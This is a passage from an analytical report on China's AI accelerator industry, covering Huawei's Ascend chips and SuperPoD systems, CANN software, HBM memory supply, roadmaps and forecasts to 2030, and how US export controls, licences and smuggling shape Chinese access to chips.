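| 950PR at $11,900 | 0.17 | 2.0× | 0.13 | 1.5× |

The price of the 950PR has also risen, from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000 ($11,900), but it is still much better value. The two cards share a logic die, so fast memory presumably accounts for most of the 170,000-yuan difference in price. Chinese chipmakers buy this memory on the grey market at several times what foreign buyers pay. The older 910C has risen from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000.

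These ratios compare what a Chinese company and an American company get for their money. They are of little use for understanding a Chinese company's choice between the two chips, because it cannot legally import a B300 at the American price.

### Linking thousands of chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. In 2025 it introduced the CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks (Huawei sells the hardware as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD). Nvidia's comparable product, the NVL72, joins 72 chips in one rack. An NVL72 with B300 chips has the peak computing power of about 164 H100s, measured at 8 bits. A CloudMatrix has the peak computing power of about 300 H100s, measured at 16 bits, because it uses more than five times as many chips as the NVL72. Customers had installed over 1,000 of Huawei's systems by September 2026, according to Huawei's *Advancing the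 Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026).

Nvidia's NVL72 and Huawei's CloudMatrix both have non-blocking networks, in which all the chips can send data at full speed at the same time, whichever chips they are sending to. Each B300 in an NVL72 can send 0.9 terabytes per second, and each 910C in a CloudMatrix can send 0.4.

Connecting chips through switches gets expensive as the system grows. A switch with *k* ports can join *k* chips. Joining more takes extra layers of switches, and each switch below the top layer must have as many ports facing up as facing down, or traffic will queue. Two layers can then join *k*²/2 chips and three can join *k*³/4. With 64-port switches, one layer can join 64 chips, two can join 2,048 and three can join 65,536. A system of 8,192 chips therefore needs three layers, which use five switch ports for every port on a chip, compared with one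 in a single-layer system.

A non-blocking network for 8,192 chips is therefore possible in theory, but the cables and optical parts make it unworkable in practice. Xu says copper cables can connect at most two cabinets, so nearly all the long links have to be optical, and optical parts use a lot of power and fail more often. Huawei says even a newer system of 4,096 chips would need 48,000 conventional optical modules, almost twelve per chip. Its own optical component cuts the number to 5,500 and saves 550 kilowatts.

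Huawei designed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD to connect up to 8,192 chips in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and up to eight pods joined by a further layer of switches. Each chip can send 1 terabyte per second into the network, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested. Nvidia's systems have a similar problem at a smaller scale, because bandwidth drops from 0.9 to 0.1 terabytes per second when data leaves the rack. Huawei has not published the speed between distant parts of the SuperPoD, so outsiders cannot tell how well the largest version would work.

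Xu claimed that the full Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's first Rubin system, with 56.8 times as many processors. Nvidia was then counting dies, and each Rubin package contains two. Counted by package, the Atlas 950 would have 114 times as many chips, which again makes each Rubin worth about 17 Ascends. The version that Huawei exhibited in July 2026 had only 1,024 chips. At 4-bit precision, these reach about 2,050 petaflops, compared with 2,520 for a single Rubin rack.

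The successor has also become smaller. In 2025 Xu announced an Atlas 960 with 15,488 chips, but the Atlas 960E that Huawei presented a year later takes up to 4,096. 董 reports in *华为全联接大会* that air-cooled and liquid-cooled versions are due to go on sale in the third and fourth quarters of 2027.

Huawei argues that large pods raise utilisation, the share of peak arithmetic that a training run achieves. It says communication takes over 40 per cent of training time in a cluster of 100,000 chips in ordinary eight-chip servers, and that pods of about 4,000 chips gave 2.75 times the utilisation in its simulations. Another Huawei executive gave a smaller gain, from 20 to 35 per cent (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). If communication takes 40 per cent of the time, removing all of it makes a run 1.67 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6). Even the smaller claim, which amounts to 1.75 times the utilisation,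 would therefore need almost perfect networking. The larger one would need communication to take 64 per cent of the time before the change, or big savings elsewhere.

The design suits some inference work well. Many large language models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. If an operator spreads the experts over more chips, each chip has fewer parameters to hold and fetch. The chips must then exchange a great many very short messages, so latency and the number of messages a chip can handle matter more than the link's bandwidth.

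DeepSeek spread the experts of its V4.1 Flash model over 64 cards instead of 32 and improved its software, and the output of each card rose to 2.75 times its earlier level, from 2,469 tokens per second to about 6,800. But 64 chips would also fit in one of Nvidia's racks, so this is not yet evidence that connecting thousands is worthwhile. Huawei's design is least suited to work that moves a lot of data between distant chips. For such work, programmers have to arrange the calculation so that most data stays within a rack.

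### CANN and CUDA

Developers usually write AI models in a general framework such as PyTorch. The framework passes each step of the calculation to a kernel, a small program tuned for a particular chip. CUDA is Nvidia's collection of kernels, compilers and other programming tools. Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips is CANN, which it first released in 2018.

Software can matter more than a generation of hardware. In a test cited by Epoch AI, the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. Epoch AI also reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Chinese chips were doing well in inference,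 but their makers were still struggling with training.

CUDA programs have been hard to move to Ascend partly because of how the chips work. Earlier Ascends applied one instruction to a long row of numbers at a time, which uses silicon efficiently but forces programmers to arrange their data in neat blocks. CUDA programmers write instructions for a single thread, and Nvidia's hardware runs thousands of threads side by side. The Ascend 950 can work both ways. It also reads memory in 128-byte pieces instead of 512-byte ones, so it fetches less unneeded data when the data it needs is scattered. Both changes should make it easier to move CUDA programs to Ascend, although developers who tuned their code for the older chips may have to rewrite much of it.

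Huawei has also opened up most of CANN so that outsiders can find and fix its faults. 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), which reprints a company announcement, says that 61 per cent of CANN's developers now come from outside Huawei and that more than 5,200 are active each month. It also says that developers have trained over 40 models on Ascend from the start, and that PyTorch's official site now offers Ascend support for direct installation, a first for a Chinese platform. These figures measure CANN's use, not how much of a chip's peak speed it delivers.

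Nvidia also has the advantage that its customers need to learn only one system, while China has many chip designers, most with their own tools. Cambricon, based in Beijing, is probably the strongest after Huawei. Its current flagship, the 590, has about 80 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's A100 from 2020, or a quarter of an H100's, and it is preparing a successor provisionally called the 690. Iluvatar CoreX has doubled its deliveries to ByteDance, TikTok's developer, to 100,000 chips this year. MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren also sell accelerators, and Alibaba and Baidu design their own.

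In China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026), a Moore Threads executive says that adapting to each company's tools costs developers too much, and that the industry wants one set of code to run on all Chinese chips. DeepSeek is working toward this with TileLang, a programming language and compiler. A developer writes a kernel once in TileLang, and each chipmaker adapts the compiler once to its own hardware.

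### The roadmap to 2030

In September 2025, Huawei planned to release the Ascend 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027. A year later, it split the chip into two versions and moved the planned release of the DT up to the first quarter of 2027 and that of the PR to the third. It also gave figures for the next two generations, though those for the 980 are preliminary.

| Chip | Planned release | 8-bit petaflops | 4-bit petaflops | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
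|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 |

Most of the improvement since the first plan is in 4-bit speed, which is useful mainly for inference and has roughly doubled for the 960PR and the 970. The 970's planned 8-bit speed, which matters more for training, has fallen from 4 petaflops to 3.6.

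Better manufacturing will contribute little to the extra speed. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960's logic dies on the same N+3 process as the 950's, and the 970's on a process only about 20 per cent denser. Huawei must therefore get most of the gain from larger dies or more dies per package, both of which make a costly defect more likely. Its memory plans are also ambitious. According to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?*, a report on the Russian site iXBT, Huawei is to present its own HBM design, which has twice as many data lines as the latest industry standard, at a chip conference in 2027. The design requires very precise bonding of whole wafers, which could reduce yield.

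Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. That forecast used Huawei's older schedule, but the lag in computing speed is similar under the new one. In 8-bit arithmetic, the 960DT will match the H100 in early 2027, more than four years after the H100's release, and the 980 will pass the B300 in 2029, about four years after the B300's release. In 4-bit arithmetic, the 970 should pass the B300 after three years. The lag is shorter in memory bandwidth, where the 960DT is due to overtake the B300 within two years of the B300's release. The 980 should have far more bandwidth than Nvidia's Rubin but, as Inc. Russia points out, less than half its 8-bit speed, and Nvidia will have newer chips than Rubin by 2029.

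The new dates make more difference to the size of the gap. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, and McGuire had estimated a similar figure. If the 960DT appears on time, Rubin will be 8.75 times as fast. By 2028, Rubin Ultra could be no more than three times as fast as the 970 at 4 bits, based on Epoch AI's assumption of 38 petaflops for the Nvidia chip. But Nvidia also plans to release its next generation, Feynman, that year, and it will reportedly stack layers of logic made on a 1.6 nm-class process.

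Huawei's own stacking method, LogicFolding, should reach the Ascend line two years later. It fits in more transistors and shortens some of the wires between them, because a signal can cross to the next layer instead of travelling along the chip. Huawei says its first folded phone chip has 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre and either uses 41 per cent less power or runs 13 per cent faster. Heat from the inner layer has to escape through the outer one, and an accelerator gives off hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip. Huawei wants to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031 with stacked layers of 5 nm-class transistors. Even if it succeeds, Epoch AI expects the stacked chip to use more power and cost more than a single layer made on a true 1.4 nm process.

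Software could narrow the gap sooner. Nvidia's software improved partly because leading AI companies pushed its chips to their limits and exposed weaknesses, which Nvidia then fixed or designed out of the next generation. Chinese AI companies are short of computing power, so they have a strong incentive to do the same with Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's gain of 2.75 times on an unchanged chip shows how much room there is for improvement, though some of the gain came from designing the model to suit the hardware, and all of it was in inference. The 950DT pods that Huawei is building for training were still being tested in early December 2026.

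## Why China makes so few accelerators: memory, dies and foreign parts

Huawei's chips are few as well as weak. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026 and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million of its own. The average Ascend is worth 0.59 H100e. The average Nvidia chip, now usually a Blackwell Ultra or a Rubin, is worth 3.9. Nvidia therefore makes 3.9 times as many chips, each 6.6 times as powerful:

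3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

Huawei's output is 880,000 H100 equivalents, just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million, or 6 per cent at the most favourable end of the estimate. If Huawei made as many chips as Nvidia without improving them, its output in H100 equivalents would still be only about 15 per cent of Nvidia's.

The part that Huawei finds hardest to get is HBM, the stacked memory beside the logic dies.

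### How manufacturers make HBM

HBM is a stack of DRAM dies. DRAM is the ordinary working memory in phones, PCs and servers, and a company that already makes it has to add several steps to produce HBM:

1. It etches narrow, deep holes into each DRAM wafer and fills them with copper. These vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, carry signals and power between the layers.
2. It glues the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds it down to about 50 micrometres, roughly half the thickness of a sheet of paper.
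3. It cuts the wafer into dies without chipping them, then stacks eight or twelve dies and joins each to the next with tiny solder bumps.
4. It tests the stack and sends it to a packaging plant, which mounts it next to the logic dies.

A stack of HBM3E, the generation before the newest, has 1,024 data lines. Each carries up to 9.6 gigabits per second, for a total of about 1.2 terabytes per second. With common die capacities, an eight-layer stack holds 24 gigabytes and a twelve-layer stack holds 36.

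Stacking makes small faults expensive. A company that sells ordinary DRAM throws away a bad die and sells the good ones, but one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the yield of a stack with *n* layers is:

Y = *p*ⁿ

About 70 per cent of the HBM made by SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, is usable, compared with 20 to 30 per cent at CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. If the stacks have eight layers and all the losses occur in stacking, SK Hynix gets each layer right 96 per cent of the time and CXMT about 84 per cent. This modest difference per layer gives SK Hynix nearly three times as many good stacks from the same wafers. With twelve layers, the same success rates would give SK Hynix a yield of 59 per cent and CXMT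 12 per cent.

### Why CXMT is good at DRAM and still short of HBM

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) has become the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker by selling ordinary memory, which it makes without EUV machines. It has three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and it earned $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. But in late November 2026 no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron supply nearly all of it, and US rules bar them from selling it to China.

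Making HBM takes more than good DRAM dies. As of September 2025, CXMT had not yet installed the equipment it needed to convert its ordinary production lines to HBM, according to Patel and colleagues. Export controls cover some of that equipment, including American machines that fill the vias with copper and bonding machines made for HBM3 by the Korean company Hanmi. CXMT can get around much of this because it stockpiled tools in 2024, can buy etching machines from Japan, and can use older bonding machines that are slower but add little cost. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to convert the lines eventually, but thought well-aimed controls could slow it greatly.

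CXMT also has a commercial reason to expand HBM production slowly. Its main business had a gross margin of almost 85 per cent in the first half of 2026, because memory is scarce everywhere. Moving a wafer to HBM means giving up ordinary DRAM sales at that margin, and at current yields most of the HBM stacks from that wafer will fail. The prospectus for its July share listing includes no HBM project. But Chinese chip designers need HBM badly enough to pay grey-market prices, and the government wants domestic chips to replace Nvidia's.

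CXMT is moving ahead despite the losses and has sent HBM3 samples to Huawei. In late August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. These were trial runs, and in late October the company expected to begin limited production within two months. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, and one person familiar with the plans expected it to cost more than foreign HBM3E.

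Alibaba's chip division and Cambricon are testing CXMT's HBM3E memory and could use it in products in 2027, when CXMT plans to expand output, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. A packaging plant in Shanghai costing at least $2.5 billion is due by the end of 2026. People familiar with CXMT say it is three to five years behind the leaders, and Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint called its HBM "unproven at scale", according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*.

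### Four sources of memory for 2026

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output from the number of chips each source of memory could support. The H100e figures below are based on each chip's peak speed.

| Memory | Chip | Chips | H100e | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 | 43% |
| HBM stockpiled by 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | 39% |
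| Chinese-made HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 121,000 | 14% |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | 5% |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | |

Half of the chips, then, probably do not use HBM. The 950PR's memory appears to be something close to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory used in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. Huawei calls the memory a proprietary HBM and does not name the manufacturer. Epoch AI thinks it is not HBM because the chip's bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies for that. The figure of 750,000 comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

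The 910C estimate starts with the 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese companies had bought by the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. A 910C uses eight stacks and its predecessor, the 910B, uses four, so the roughly 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs that Huawei made from the stockpile contain about 6.1 million. One package in five fails and its memory is lost, so Huawei used about 7.6 million stacks in total. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 350,000 more 910C packages, of which 280,000 should work.

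Smuggled memory accounts for the other 150,000. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei put HBM smuggled in 2025 into that year's 910Cs and so saved part of the stockpile for 2026. It estimated the quantity from the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung memory that analysts suspect of supplying restricted HBM to China. It treated revenue above the usual level as HBM sales at $15 per gigabyte. Patel and colleagues allege that the two companies sent HBM to China inside non-functional chips, from which buyers could presumably recover the memory. Patel and colleagues also thought the shipments had stopped by September 2025, because revenue had returned to normal. Revenue can rise for many other reasons, and Epoch AI itself calls the estimate highly speculative.

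The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM depends on forecasts that CXMT would increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of the resulting memory, and adds a little from XMC, a smaller company in Wuhan. It also allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator, so wafers that CXMT starts after July do not count towards 2026. It expects these 950DTs to have 96 gigabytes of memory instead of the 144 that Huawei advertises, because CXMT is more likely to manage stacks of eight layers than twelve.

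Epoch AI's forecast of 320,000 950DTs for the year is probably the weakest of the four figures. Huawei would need almost a million working stacks of HBM3-class memory, in a year when CXMT was still sending out samples and nobody had confirmed any production at XMC. Huawei may have an undisclosed supplier, or it may make fewer 950DTs than forecast. Customers want more than it can make. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of them, half the forecast, in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to *Huawei-Aktie*, an article on the German site finanzen.net.

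Shipments so far suggest that 1.5 million is possible but high. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from 300,000 a year earlier, according to figures from the market researcher IDC cited in World Journal's *瑞銀：中國算力大爆發 國產AI晶片市占2028年上看88％*. It would have to ship more than 900,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to do so.

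### Foreign parts in Chinese chips

Many of Huawei's Ascend chips contain foreign silicon, although people usually call them domestic because Huawei designs them. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, in which analysts found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

TSMC needs a US licence to make accelerator dies for Huawei. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei still obtained more than 2.9 million of them by having other companies place the orders. Epoch AI values the wafers at about $500 million and names Sophgo as the buyer. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* describes TSMC as a victim of deception, while Patel and colleagues blame poor screening of customers. They also believed in 2025 that Huawei was still using shell companies to get network switches and server processors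 from TSMC, which would leave SMIC more capacity for accelerators.

Each 910C needs two logic dies, so the 2.9 million dies from TSMC are enough for at most 1.45 million chips. Huawei shipped about 805,000 Ascends in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs and most of the rest were 910Bs, which have one die each. Those chips contain about 1.46 million logic dies, half the number that came from TSMC. SMIC was also making Ascend dies by then, but Huawei could have filled that year's orders with TSMC dies alone.

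China also built its memory stockpile mostly by buying before US restrictions took effect. The United States announced restrictions on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung had plenty to sell because it had failed to win much business from Western accelerator makers. According to Patel and colleagues, it shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, out of 11.4 million in total. They say months of press reports about the coming rule gave buyers time to prepare. This memory reached China before the deadline, unlike the HBM that dealers have smuggled in since.

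### When the stockpiles run out

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up its TSMC dies by about the middle of 2026 and its foreign HBM sooner. Epoch AI expects the HBM to last until the end of 2026.

SMIC can replace the TSMC dies, but analysts disagree about how quickly. Patel and colleagues thought 20,000 wafers a month, a fraction of SMIC's advanced capacity, would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a year, and they expected up to 1.2 million in the last quarter of 2025 alone. JP Morgan expected Chinese factories to supply Huawei with the equivalent of only 600,000 to 650,000 dies of 700 mm² in all of 2025, and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026.

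An Ascend 950 contains about 800 mm² of logic, so JP Morgan's figure for 2026 would be enough for only about 700,000 to 745,000 chips, or somewhat more if the smaller dies yield better. Epoch AI expects 1.07 million, but its estimate treats memory as the only limit. Epoch AI acknowledges that its projections would be upper bounds if logic dies or packaging ran short first. Logic dies may or may not run short before memory. SMIC has expanded since JP Morgan made its forecast, which was a year old by late 2026, but orders from Huawei's competitors have also grown.

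Replacing the HBM will take longer. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and that Huawei's total output would fall. Instead, Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in the first half of 2026. The prediction seems to have failed mainly because of the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Patel and colleagues had considered this option but thought it unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. Huawei avoided much of the problem by using the chip for prefill, where memory speed matters least.

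Huawei may keep making accelerators with slow memory. Epoch AI saw no sign of this in the roadmap available at the time, but Huawei has since added the 960PR, which also has slow memory. Such chips keep the number of accelerators up but do little for decode or training.

Huawei's own HBM design would not remove the yield problem. It calls for bonding five whole wafers copper to copper, without solder bumps, according to World Journal's *華為研發新HBM晶片 標榜性能超越韓廠*. Bonding whole wafers prevents the manufacturer from picking out good dies first. If 90 per cent of the dies on each wafer work, only 59 per cent of five-layer stacks will, even with perfect bonding. Huawei also has no memory factory, so it still needs another company to make the DRAM.

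### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

Banks expect Chinese chips to make up most of China's market within two years, while Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's if Huawei depends on Chinese HBM. These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the banks are predicting shares of the Chinese market and Epoch AI is comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's.

| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
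|---|---|---|---|---|
| JP Morgan: chips from all Chinese designers | 2 million | 3 million | 5 million | – |
| UBS: chips from all Chinese designers | – | 3.7 million | 5.5 million | 10.4 million |
| Epoch AI: Huawei, Chinese HBM only (H100e) | 0.12 million | – | just under 1 million | 12–18 million (optimistic case) |
| Epoch AI: Nvidia (H100e) | 23 million | – | nearly 100 million | – |

The JP Morgan figures come from UDN's *美收緊晶片出口管制 摩根大通估2028年陸產AI晶片自供率達8成*. Even the 5.5 million chips that UBS expects from Chinese designers in 2028 would leave them far behind Nvidia. If every chip matched the planned Ascend 960, at about 1 H100e, their combined output would be less than 6 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. If every chip matched the faster Ascend 970, the figure would be about 10 per cent.

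The number of chips that Huawei can make in 2028 depends heavily on how much memory it puts in each one. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei will get roughly 270 million gigabytes of Chinese HBM that year, enough for about 930,000 Ascend 960s with 288 gigabytes each or 2.8 million chips with 96 gigabytes. Huawei made about 45 per cent of the Chinese accelerators shipped in the first half of 2026, and the same share of the 5.5 million that UBS forecasts would be 2.5 million. Both forecasts could therefore be right about the memory supply. But putting less memory in each chip would require more logic dies for the same amount of HBM, and SMIC might then become the limit.

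Optimists and everyone else also disagree about logic die production because of SMIC's yield. Patel and colleagues calculated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, equivalent to about 4 million H100e. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the dies for 5 million chips would take about 40,000 wafers a month, two-thirds of the advanced capacity they forecast for SMIC. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the dies would take about 285,000 wafers a month, several times SMIC's capacity.

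Self-sufficiency percentages are harder to interpret than chip counts. JP Morgan expects Chinese chips to meet about 80 per cent of domestic demand by 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025, and UBS forecasts an 88 per cent market share. Morgan Stanley expects about 70 per cent by 2030, according to 杨 in *大摩重磅报告：GPU与XPU，谁将胜出？*. Market share is a share of what companies manage to buy, so it rises when foreign chips disappear, even if buyers can't get enough chips. UBS expects domestic supply to fall 20 to 30 per cent short of demand in 2027 and 2028.

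Chinese companies' share of the accelerators shipped in China rose from 41 per cent in 2025 to about 64 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures in World Journal's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%*. The market did not grow, as total shipments were about 2 million in those six months and 4 million in the whole of 2025. Domestic designers shipped more, while Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 per cent.

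Nvidia has also proved harder to displace than some analysts expected. The investment bank Bernstein forecast that Nvidia's share would drop to 8 per cent in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, but IDC put it at 34 per cent in the first half.

Nvidia's growing lead in arithmetic per gigabyte of memory will partly offset Huawei's gains in memory supply. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese factories, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so they can do nearly 200 times as much arithmetic in total. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in memory to shrink to 11 times by 2028 and its lead in arithmetic per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, which would still give it about 100 times as much total arithmetic. Huawei's output would reach 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's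 when measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode.

Smuggling could not make up the difference either. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, it would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. At $15 per gigabyte, that memory would cost more than $40 billion, an amount Epoch AI considers implausible.

The forecast for 2030 depends most on how fast China can build memory factories. In its optimistic case, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30 per cent of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, which is 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia should produce in 2028. The calculation assumes that the Ascend 980 reaches 16 petaflops at 4 bits, but Huawei now plans 28 petaflops. That would raise the total by three-quarters for work that can use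 4-bit numbers, though the planned 8-bit speed is close to what Epoch AI assumed.

Two million wafers is well above other projections. TweakTown reports a forecast of 1.41 million a month for all of China in 2030, including 950,000 for CXMT. In 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to reach only 490,000. Reaching the higher figures depends on getting a great many lithography machines. Tom's Hardware reports that some analysts expect Chinese-made immersion scanners to remove that limit after 2028. They also think a proposed US law, the MATCH Act, could delay new factories for a couple of years if it cuts off foreign machines before the Chinese ones are ready.

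## What counts as smuggling, and what is legal purchase or rental

Chinese companies also get computing power from American-designed chips, and much of that trade has been legal. Smuggling means physically moving restricted chips into China without the required US licence. Diversion is a wider term for sending a restricted chip to a user or destination other than the one declared or licensed. A Chinese company that secretly buys restricted chips and runs them in Malaysia is involved in diversion but not smuggling. If it rents time on chips that another company owns there, it may be involved in neither.

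| Route | Where the chips run | Position under US rules | Who breaks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips designed to fall under the limits (H20) | China | No licence needed until April 2025, licence needed since | An exporter who ships without a licence |
| Licensed chips (H200, MI325X) | China | Lawful within the terms of the licence | An exporter or buyer who breaks those terms |
| Remote access | Outside China | Widely treated as lawful until November 2026 | A chip supplier or data centre operator without a licence, where one is needed |
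| Diversion of finished chips | China or elsewhere | Unlawful | Anyone who knowingly sends the chips on |
| Parts obtained by deception | China, inside Chinese-designed chips | Unlawful | The company that hides the real customer, and a supplier who knows |

The US rules still apply to a chip after its first sale. They cover exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that where a restriction depends on the user, a seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of who the user is. Being aware of a high probability counts as knowledge, so a seller who ignores obvious warning signs can break the law.

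China does not enforce these rules. Selling restricted chips is not a crime inside China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The people who get the chips to the Chinese border face the most legal risk.

### Chips built to fit the limits

Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the US restricted its sale to China. Epoch AI estimates that these chips had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, which implies roughly 1.5 million chips at around $12,000 each. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments because of the restriction, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). An H20 that a dealer took into China without a licence in May 2025 was smuggled, although Nvidia could have legally sold the same chip there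 in March.

A buyer can also put a legal chip to a restricted use. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, pointed to reports that Tencent had used H20s to train its Hunyuan-Large model. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that he argued the training probably required a cluster powerful enough to count as a supercomputer under US rules, which restrict the use of chips in supercomputers. He inferred this from the size of the model and did not claim to know what hardware Tencent had installed.

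### Licences for the H200 and MI325X

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released normally confidential government licensing records. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved about 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If each H200 counts as 1 H100e and each MI325X as about 1.3, the approved chips would have had at least four times the computing power of all those H20s, and about as much as Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

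Vishal Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, gives a breakdown for some of the largest buyers:

| Buyer | Approved from Nvidia | Approved from AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | about 75,000 |
| ByteDance | about 75,000 | about 75,000 |
| Didi | 24,780 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |

The number 75,000 recurs so often that it looks like a cap on what each buyer could order from each chipmaker. Alibaba had asked for about 950,000 chips, while Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD got everything they asked for, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

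Approval did not guarantee delivery, and the records list the orders in the table as not shipped. In May 2026, about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200, but none had received any. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few (Outlook India, 2026).

Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, that is 80,000 chips. This is about 9 per cent of the number approved, but these chips have more than a third of the computing power of all the H20s China had imported before April 2025.

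Nvidia has since stopped shipping Hopper chips to China. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, announced this in November without giving a reason, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Barkha Mathur, 2026). AMD has said only that it complies with US export law, so the number of MI325Xs that reached China is unknown.

The approvals also set off a dispute about military buyers, whom the January 2026 rule excludes. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which together received permission for 272,000 chips, are all on a Pentagon list of companies it links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, the former US official who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations paper on China's chip deficit, called the approvals "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had reviewed them seriously. The timing of the listings weakens this criticism somewhat.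 The Pentagon listed Tencent in January 2025, but it listed the other three briefly in February 2026 and again in June, after Commerce had approved their licences. Tencent's 150,000 chips are 17 per cent of the total, while the 31 per cent that critics cite covers all four companies.

### Beijing's own limits

The Chinese government has kept out many of the chips that Washington was willing to sell. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. Officials advised companies not to buy it, and customs officers checked shipments.

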